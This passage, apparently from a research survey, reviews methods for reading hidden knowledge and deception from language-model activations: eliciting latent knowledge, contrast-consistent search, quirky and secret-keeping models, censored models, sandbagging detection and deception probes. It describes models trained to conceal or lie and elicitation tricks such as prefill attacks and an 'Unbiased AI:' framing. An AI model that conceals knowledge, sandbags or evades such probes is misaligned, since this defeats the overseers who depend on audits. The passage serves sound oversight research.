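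Part of this difference may come from asking a yes-or-no question, because the model has to turn its judgement into "yes" or "no" before it answers, which is likely to happen in later layers. Meng and colleagues also found a late site where the model prepares to output its answer. The two studies used different models, too. But Fu and colleagues have separate evidence from training. Teaching the models new facts changed the weights more in the early and middle layers, while training the judgement changed them mostly in the late layers.

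The judgement also did not update when models learned new facts. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% after it was taught new facts, but the AUC of its judgement fell from 0.74 to 0.52, barely better than chance. The AUC fell in six of the seven models tested. Training the judgement afterwards raised the AUC above its original level in all seven, and the models kept most or all of their gains in accuracy.

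After learning the new facts, some models more often judged that they couldn't answer questions they then got right. So a model may deny knowing a fact because its judgement of what it knows is out of date. An auditor who finds the fact in the activations would have to rule this out before concluding that the model was deliberately withholding it. For the same reason, probes that predict whether a model can answer may need retraining after an update.

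### What a claim of hidden knowledge has to beat

A probe learns from labelled examples and uses thousands of numbers at every token, so it can easily beat a weak alternative. It should at least beat a classifier that sees only the question and the answer. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted whether the 4B model was right with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the probe. Wrong answers were often visibly unfinished. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about three percentage points over the best features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

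Even in a careful test, a probe can detect invalid answers without the premises. Villuri and colleagues also trained a probe on activations from conclusions alone, and it scored 0.82 on the logic task, compared with 0.96 when the model had the premises. Many of the invalid conclusions must have been implausible by themselves. When the researchers only swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so in that case it depended on the premises.

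The next baseline is everything the model's outputs reveal, including the answer's probability, the model's judgement of whether the answer is true, and the agreement between repeated samples. The researcher should fit these scores to the same labelled examples as the probe, then measure how much the activations add. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60% of the probe's signal on average across 14 models, and that the outputs could not replace the remaining 40%.

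Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined more of these sources. Their baseline used the prompt, the answer's text and length, output probabilities and repeated samples. Adding activations from Llama 3.1 8B raised the AUC for detecting errors by 0.004 on an open-ended task and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the model's response.

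The open-ended task left little room for activations to improve error detection. The models had to name entries in catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and the detector had to flag invented entries. For Qwen, the entry names alone predicted errors with an AUC of 0.98. The small gain from activations on this easy task doesn't show that they would add little on a harder one.

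Neither baseline rules out that the model could give the answer if asked differently. To test this, researchers have to reword the question, reverse it, supply context and let the model reason. If the answer then appears, the model had the knowledge, but researchers could have found it without examining activations. Comparing the results with those from another model's activations shows whether the probe detects something specific to the model under study.

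Gekhman and colleagues' result passes several of these tests. They compared answers to the same question, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising easy questions, and it beat all three output scores on facts it had not seen in training. But they didn't fit the output scores to the probe's training examples, list the options by letter, allow reasoning or test another model's activations. If Llama's activations ranked the makers of the Volvo B58 as well as Gemma's did, the probe might be relying on how plausible each answer is in general. If only Gemma's activations put "Volvo Buses" first, and Gemma still failed to name it after reasoning and rewording, that would be much stronger evidence that Gemma had learned the fact but could not retrieve it.

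## Does a truth readout track what the model believes?

The probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" first was trained on answers people could grade, but nobody can grade an answer about whether the diamond is still in the vault. A probe could classify answers about buses correctly and still track something other than the model's knowledge on the vault question.

### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

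Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a reporter to the vault's AI. The reporter is a second output that answers questions using the same internal computation that predicts the camera footage. Developers train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and anyone watching can tell what happened. They hope to get a direct translator, which finds the diamond's location in the AI's own model of the vault and puts it into words. But training could instead produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude.

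| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and doctors the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two kinds of case, and the reporters give identical answers in both. If the labellers make predictable mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it predicts those mistakes too.

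Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the system's own model of the world, so an honest answer can be false. They consider training that rewards a system when an evaluator accepts its answers, and that does not favor any one of the systems that do perfectly in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that does perfectly in training predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of being honest.

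The first result shows only that the bad outcome is possible. Real training favours some solutions over others, and nobody knows which of the two reporters it would favour. The theorem also covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour, so developers might still be able to choose between the reporters by examining the network's internals.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to do this and found a possible failure for each. Developers could penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a whole human picture of the world. But if the AI's own model is vast, translating from it could be even more complicated. Developers could also favour reporters that rely on early steps of the AI's computation. The AI normally has to work out what happens to the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so the translator could answer sooner.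 This approach fails if a thief doctors the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice. The AI can then work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond is gone.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. A bad reporter could get around this by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

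A linear probe is about the simplest reporter possible, too simple to simulate a person's reasoning by itself. But language models learn to predict what people write, so they may already represent what people tend to believe, and a probe would only have to find that representation.

### When people lack the concept

A direct translator needs human concepts to translate into. Suppose the AI's plan exploits an undiscovered effect in transistors that corrupts the vault's memory under conditions that look harmless. People could not follow an explanation of the theft, but they would understand a report that the diamond is gone, and that is enough to reject the plan.

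Reading out the truth is harder if nothing in the AI's model corresponds to what people are asking about. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions about society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. If someone asks it whether a particular voter wants a new law, its model contains no fact that answers the question. It could predict what the voter would say, but that would mean simulating people after all. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which people would not recognise the AI's internal categories as concepts at all.

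Teaching people the missing concepts might be too expensive. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could be much cheaper to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Friedl and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They ask what it would mean for the system to answer honestly about something that its model doesn't represent.

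Truth probes don't help with this, because they can only score sentences that somebody has written.

### A search without labels

If human labels cause the problem, researchers could try to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this purpose. CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of the two answers to a clear yes-or-no question is right.

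For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write two texts. One, x+, ends in "Yes", and the other, x−, ends in "No". They run the model on both and save the activations. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from each x+ and the average "No" activation from each x−. They then train a linear probe p, which gives each text a number between 0 and 1, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

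(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always gave 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term pushes the smaller number towards 0. Scores of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy in their tests.

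Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers scored 67.2%, even after the researchers adjusted the threshold so that each model gave both answers equally often. A probe trained on correct labels scored 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with questions that already had wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Starting the prompt with correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result therefore may not show that CCS can recover what a model knows when the model has been led to answer falsely. Burns and colleagues did not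 test CCS on a model that was lying.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the CCS loss just as well. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they have an even number of letters. It gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the loss is (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0. For a question with an odd number of letters, the loss is (0 − 0)² + 0² = 0.

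They also proved that, with a slightly corrected version of the loss, one can reverse any probe's outputs on any chosen set of questions without changing its loss. These proofs place no limit on what the probe can compute, whereas a linear probe may be unable to count letters. In practice, the feature the search finds depends on what stands out most in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and used CCS to classify them as positive or negative. They then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

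Real data rarely contain anything so crude, so the next prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a subtler version, the task was to name the topic of a text. The prompt included a note that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not include her answer for that text. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would have. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

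The probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the prompt stated her opinion, the probes may only have detected whether the final "positive" or "negative" matched the word she had used. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, which would lead a model that predicts text to expect her opinion next. Under any of these explanations, the search found something other than the review's sentiment, even though a probe trained on correct labels could find that sentiment in the activations.

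Stricter consistency rules would probably exclude the banana/shed feature, but they might not exclude Alice's opinions, because a person's opinions can be as consistent as the facts. Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns's suggestion that a model may have only a few truth-like features, which people could list to pick out the model's own knowledge. They argue that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. So a search without labels can still find a human simulator.

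### Directions for truth

Probes trained with labels give better evidence that models represent something close to truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran LLaMA-2 models on simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and recorded the activations at the full stop. They took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as a candidate direction for truth.

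In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified translations of Spanish words as correct or incorrect with more than 95% accuracy. These two kinds of statement have very little in common except that they can be true or false.

The probes measured more than how probable a sentence was. "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" is true but improbable, because even after "does not mean" the model assigns a higher probability to the real translation. Across such sentences, truth and log-probability had a correlation of −0.89 in the largest model. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict.

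Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the direction. They added it to the activations for false translations and asked the model to label each translation as true or false. On their scale, 0 means nothing changed and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as true ones. A direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. A probe trained by logistic regression, the standard method, classified the translations about equally well, but its direction scored only 0.33.

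A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe found. The intervention test can also be misleading. A direction learned from probable and improbable text scored 0.70 on that test even though it was bad at telling true statements from false ones, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

Their statements were also all uncontroversial, so the true ones were also commonly believed. They acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish truth from common belief. A probe for common belief would have passed all of these tests but would fail on the doctored camera.

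Ordinary training might produce a direction like this because it helps predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a setting in which true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. A model can better predict what comes next in such text if it can tell which kind it is reading. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones. If large models learn the distinction in this way, they could encode a myth as true when most texts repeat it as fact.

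### Models that get it wrong for Bob

Marks and Tegmark's models had not been trained to output falsehoods. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to do so in certain contexts. Each model answers correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a particular mistake when "Bob" appears. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 41 + 23 = 74 true and 41 + 23 = 64 false. They trained 96 of these quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks.

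In the main test, they trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and used them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Averaged over models and tasks, a probe that had learned Bob's mistakes had an AUC of 0.53 for the true answers. A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The best method reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. Probes generalised best from the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead.

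CCS recovered 54% of the same gap when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15% when they trained it on unlabelled questions from both characters, as its designers intended, although this should have given it an advantage.

These are good results for probes, and they show that a network can hold the right answer in its middle layers while outputting a wrong one. The fine-tuning made this fairly likely, because it rewarded each network for producing both Alice's answers and Bob's. A probe trained on Alice's questions could have learned either the truth or what the model was about to output, and Bob's questions distinguish the two. They don't distinguish the truth from what the labeller believed, as the question about the vault requires, because the labels for Alice's questions were always right.

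### Two kinds of false answer

Later studies made the falsehoods more realistic. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built two sets of plausible true and false statements, one from data tables and one from models' own answers to questions. In two open models, they only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and probes still did not generalise well to statements the models had generated. Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes for errors transferred mainly between tasks that require similar skills. This suggests that a model has several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

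Cheang and colleagues, who concluded that internal states mainly reflect recall, offer an explanation for some of these failures based on two kinds of hallucination. An unassociated hallucination is a guess that hardly depends on the subject's name. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston might say that she was born in Portland. An associated hallucination comes from a link the model has learned. For example, a model that has learned a lot about Barack Obama might say that he was born in Chicago, because the two names appear together so often. The same link would give the right answer if the question were where he studied.

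To sort the false answers, they stopped the end of the prompt from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the false answer as an associated hallucination. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

| | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
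|---|---|---|
| AUC of a probe at the last token, Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| AUC of a probe at the last token, Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Refusals after training Llama to refuse this kind | 33% | 82% |

Associated hallucinations may be especially common in ordinary use, because they mostly concern well-known subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular.

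The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the answers somewhat favours their conclusion, because they count a hallucination as associated only if it depends on the subject about as strongly as a correct answer does. But they also disturbed the vectors at the subject and at the last token, and in those tests too the associated hallucinations behaved much like correct answers. Still, AUCs of 0.63 and 0.69 are above chance, so the activations contain some information that separates these errors from true answers.

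The Obama example is clear evidence against a truth detector, but less clear evidence against a readout of belief. If the model treats Chicago as Obama's birthplace in everything it does, a probe that marks "Obama was born in Chicago" as true has correctly read the model's false belief. If the same model would direct a tourist to Honolulu to see where Obama was born, the probe has detected only that Obama and Chicago are associated. Cheang and colleagues labelled each answer by whether it was correct, so their scores don't distinguish these cases.

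### What would make an internal state a belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for judging whether a model's internal representation counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A truth probe can meet some of them without meeting all four.

A readout is accurate if it is usually right about things one would expect the model to know, and Marks and Tegmark's probes did well by this measure. A readout that was also right about facts the model could never have learned would be suspicious, because its information would have to come from something else, such as the wording of the statements.

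A coherent readout gives related statements scores that fit together. If it gives 0.9 to "Denver is in Vietnam", it should give about 0.1 to the negation, and it should never score "Denver is in Vietnam and Lima is in Peru" above either half. Marks and Tegmark report that an earlier truth probe by other researchers failed on sentences containing "not". In one middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter model they studied, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and the negated statements separated along another, nearly perpendicular direction. Training probes on both kinds of statement helped. The CCS loss penalizes incoherence under negation, but the banana experiment shows that this doesn't make CCS a readout of belief.

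Uniformity requires the same readout to work across subjects and kinds of statement. The results of Servedio and colleagues and of Orgad and colleagues are evidence that current probes don't meet this requirement. A model could still have something like beliefs about geography and about arithmetic if it represented them differently, but no single truth direction would work for both.

The last criterion is that the model uses the state to produce its behaviour. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence for this, but in only one task, labelling statements as true or false. If they had made the model accept that the Spanish word "fruta" means "goat", and it then translated "fruta" as "goat" in a recipe, the case that the state is a belief would be much stronger.

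Use is also the criterion that best separates a model's own belief from its representation of someone else's. A representation of common opinion could be accurate on most subjects, coherent and uniform. In the vault, it should affect what the AI predicts people will say about the diamond, but not what it predicts a scale hidden under the pedestal will read, since that depends on where the diamond is. A probe direction that changes the predicted reading is a better candidate for the AI's belief than one that changes only the predicted opinions. So far, researchers have mostly tested truth directions on simple judgements, where the two kinds of representation would have the same effect.

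Some researchers would rather avoid the word "belief". Farquhar and colleagues mention the debate about whether language models believe anything, but they mainly want access to whatever in the weights lets the model make successful predictions.

### Useful without being universal

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works whatever a network learns, so they abandon a proposal as soon as they find one plausible way it could fail. Burns and colleagues treat the problem as an empirical one that people can make progress on with current models. By that standard, a readout can be useful even if it fails on some subjects or some kinds of falsehood.

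Mallen and colleagues add that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or human judgement, as long as it makes different mistakes. For example, suppose human reviewers miss 20% of a model's false claims and a probe misses 30%. If their misses are independent, only 6% of the false claims get past both. If the probe misses everything the reviewers miss, as a human simulator would, 20% still get through.

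A monitor may be able to flag suspicious answers without deciding what is true. Mallen and colleagues recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual their responses to other questions were by comparison. The best versions of this detector, fitted without any of Bob's questions, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. The detector generally worked less well on tasks where the models had not properly learned Bob's mistakes, so it was probably not just reacting to a different name. A person would still have to find out what was wrong with the flagged answers.

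Users of a limited readout also need to know where it doesn't apply. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples for Mistral. Their method compares only the part of each model's activations that the probes can detect, and it shows where the transferred monitor's coverage has gaps.

The case for partial readouts depends on the probe making different mistakes from people, and nobody can check that directly on questions people can't answer. But researchers can imitate the situation by training a probe on labels from people who have less information than the researchers do. Bowman and colleagues call this approach sandwiching, and Mallen and colleagues describe their own experiments as related to it. In a real version of the vault, the labellers would see only the camera footage, while the researchers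 would also know where the diamond was. If someone doctored the camera and the probe repeated the labellers' mistakes, the probe would be a human simulator.

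## Can a readout catch a model that is hiding something?

Most of the false answers in those experiments were mistakes, or errors that researchers had trained a model to make for a particular user. A model that conceals something also uses the information that it denies or withholds. Researchers can train a model to conceal a secret in this way, then check whether an auditor who doesn't know the secret can recover it. Because they chose the secret, they can score the auditor's guesses.

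### Models with a planted secret

Cywiński and colleagues ran this test on three families of models:

- The Taboo models, versions of Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never say it. The word doesn't appear in their training data, so they had to infer it from 300 conversations full of hints.
- The Secret Side Constraint model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary request along with a second instruction in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. It follows the hidden instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but won't decode it for the user.
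- The User Gender models, also versions of Gemma 2 9B, act on the user's gender but deny knowing it.

The researchers first checked that each model had learned its secret. A User Gender model, for example, had to choose between two answers, and the right one depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well on such tasks as unaltered models that had the secret in their prompts.

The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess it from a single exchange. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the hidden instruction. In the baseline, it received only the prompt and the reply. In other conditions it also received a reading of the audited model's activations, such as the top words from the logit lens or the labels of active features in a sparse autoencoder.

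With everyday requests as prompts, these readings made the auditor considerably more successful in most cases. Readings from the unaltered models gave little or no help, so the useful information came from the planted secret. Lists of words helped more than feature labels, which tended to be broader.

When the prompts asked about the secret directly, the readings still helped with the hidden instruction and the gender, but two prompting methods did much better. In a prefill attack, the researchers write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In the other method, the model completes a message from the user. The assistant has just refused to reveal the secret but invited a guess, and the researchers start the user's next message with "Yes, it's:". Both methods recovered the gender and the hidden instruction more than 90% of the time.

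A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, so the activations during a refusal often contain nothing for a tool to find. To complete the text "My secret is:", the model has to retrieve the secret. Training also taught the models to withhold their secrets in replies they write as the assistant, and this may not carry over to a reply that someone else has begun or to a message the model writes as the user.

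Almost no method revealed the Taboo models' secret English word when the prompts were direct, because training had strongly suppressed it. Asking for the word in another language made prefill attacks more effective.

Activation readings looked more effective in the first draft of the study. For that draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models without any unrelated conversations, which biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made the readings unrealistically good on Taboo. For the revised version, they added ten unrelated examples for every one about the secret. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, an earlier paper on a Taboo model, found both prompting and activation readings effective, but the same bias may have improved its results.

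A real auditor's task would be harder because nobody would say what kind of secret to look for. But the auditor could also ask more than one question, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might reveal these secrets without special tools.

### Models that developers trained to censor

A secret that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy or hard to find because of how they planted it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying Chinese open-weight models that their developers had trained to censor political topics. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models often refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the information.

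The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such topics and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. To score the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model check them.

Three ways of getting more truthful answers worked best:

- They dropped the chat format and gave the model a document to continue. In the document, a "Chinese AI" has just given a censored answer, and the next line begins "Unbiased AI:".
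- They filled the prompt with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored topics.

Fine-tuning had its largest effect on the smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Over ten answers to each question, the model revealed 26% of the facts by default and 73% after fine-tuning. The training examples contained none of these facts, so they must have come from the model. The first two methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no method eliminated false answers. Having the model write the user's side had worked well on planted secrets, but it failed here because the models usually wrote another censored answer or stopped after a few words.

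Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods work by impairing a model's ability to hide information, so encouraging honesty may not be the main reason these methods work. Filling the prompt with random conversations was enough to make answers more truthful, and so was fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

The recovered facts also don't show what the models believe. A model that continues a document after "Unbiased AI:" is predicting what such a system would write, and it could do that from foreign newspaper reports. Like the human simulator, it would then be reproducing what people say instead of reporting its own beliefs. This makes little difference to an auditor who wants the suppressed facts, but it matters for the claim that the model's default answer contradicted its own belief.

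Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways to detect the false answers. The simplest was to show a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as having GPT-4.1-mini judge the answer. Asking a model whether its last answer contained errors was less reliable, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

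They compared this with a linear probe trained on 306 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but one began with an instruction to give accurate information and the other with an instruction to give inaccurate information. On the censored answers, the probe did nearly as well as the model's own judgement for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and worse for Qwen3-32B. The probe takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to write a judgement. But the information could also be obtained from the models' outputs by asking in the right way.

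### A concealed information test

Investigators sometimes use a concealed information test to find out whether a suspect knows details of a crime. In a burglary case, they might name several objects, only one of which the burglar used, and measure the suspect's physical response to each. Someone who knows nothing about the burglary has no reason to respond most strongly to the one the burglar used.

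Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted this test to multiple-choice questions. The model reads a question and its options, and Dingeto saves the residual-stream vector at the last token of each option. Using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto calculates a recognition direction:

w = average over questions of (x_right − average of x_wrong)

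Here x_right is the vector for the right option, and the second average covers the wrong options for the same question. For a new question, each option gets the score r = x · w, and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises. The best layer is usually in the middle of the network.

To flag possible concealment, Dingeto subtracts the score of the option the model chose from the highest score. Suppose that two models both say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and that their options have these invented scores:

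| Option | Model that hides the answer | Model that never learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Rome (chosen) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Madrid | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Vienna | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Highest score minus score of chosen option | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Like a probe trained only on the quirky models' answers to Alice, w might just predict the model's output, so Dingeto tested it on questions that the model deliberately got wrong. A probe for yes-or-no questions had scored 98.5% by reading the model's output and reversing it, but its accuracy fell to chance in this test. The multiple-choice version still picked out the right answer.

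The next table shows how often it did so. The last column gives the same measure for questions whose answers the model doesn't know. All figures are balanced across the options, and guessing would give 25%.

| Models | Questions with a hidden or removed answer | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, instructed to answer wrongly | 70–87% | 28–40% |
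| Gemma 2 9B, trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contains a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by other researchers to perform badly without a password | 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts unwanted outputs, also from other researchers | 90% | about 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B after unlearning | 39% | 35% |

The last row is the most useful for safety. A developer who claims to have removed dangerous knowledge may only have stopped the model from expressing it, and the model's outputs can look the same in both cases. Dingeto's readout tells the two cases apart in these experiments. The unlearned model had scored 85% before the knowledge was removed.

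Unlearning also damaged knowledge of other subjects. When Dingeto made the model forget only cybersecurity, the readout's accuracy fell from 91% to 68% on biology and from 76% to 51% on chemistry. A low score also doesn't show that the weights have lost the knowledge, since a little fine-tuning can restore some of it.

It was harder to tell whether a model was hiding the answer to a single question or didn't know it. For the model with the trigger, the difference between the highest score and the chosen option's score had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the best detector that used only the model's outputs. The AUCs were closer for the model with the password, at 0.89 and 0.85, and for the one with circuit breakers, at 0.85 and 0.86, where the output-based detector did slightly better. Combining the score difference with the outputs raised the AUC for these two models to 0.93 and 0.90.

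Both of those models often gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which made the answers easier to detect from the output alone. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, Dingeto sorted deliberately wrong answers by confidence. As confidence rose, the output-based detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the readout's AUC stayed near 0.95.

Some evidence also suggests that the model uses the recognition direction. Adding it to a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The effect is small, and Dingeto does not claim that the model needs this direction to answer.

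The method needs a list of possible answers, which limits how an auditor can use it. An auditor can list four cities for the Eiffel Tower, but not a secret that nobody suspects. For open questions, Dingeto built the list from the model's own sampled answers, and the readout picked the concealed answer 74% of the time. A classifier given only the text reached 68%, so much of the readout's success came from how plausible the answers were.

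The detector also uses a direction calculated from an earlier, unmodified version of the model. An auditor who has that version could ask it the question directly. The readout adds evidence about whether the modified model still has the answer, so it is better suited to checking unlearning and tampered copies than to searching for hidden knowledge in an unfamiliar model. It can't distinguish knowledge that training removed from knowledge the model never had. Like other probes, it can fail when someone optimises a model to evade it.

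### Probes for strategic deception

Other probes are meant to detect deception in general, without a list of possible answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes an influential example from 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The researchers took pairs of unfinished factual statements, put an instruction to be honest before one and an instruction to deceive before the other, and trained a linear probe to tell the resulting activations apart. They judge a new answer by averaging the probe's scores over all its tokens.

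Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the published code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across ordinary answers, although the described method scores whole answers. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

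This kind of probe learns from instructions to deceive, so it may respond to many effects of those instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that these probes often flag fiction and role-play, perhaps because they detect a difference between factual and creative writing. Cooney and colleagues also cite Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues, on which the probe performed near chance in many settings.

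They then ran their own comparison at the UK's AI Security Institute. They prompted 31 models, with between two billion and a trillion parameters, to lie, and detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. They also trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations or a belief about the user's gender, and asked about it. They asked about habits the models didn't have too, so that some denials would be honest.

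The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| New probe, read as the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
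| Classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from a misplaced threshold, as it did when Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic puzzle. The first probe still ranked lies above honest denials about three quarters of the time, but its threshold had been set on ordinary answers. An auditor who didn't already know which answers were lies would have trouble finding a better threshold. Another language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, although Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

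They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. For example, an auditor could not use these detectors to say, with at least 95% confidence, that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. They think it more plausible that detectors could contribute to an audit alongside other tools.

### Better results on the same models

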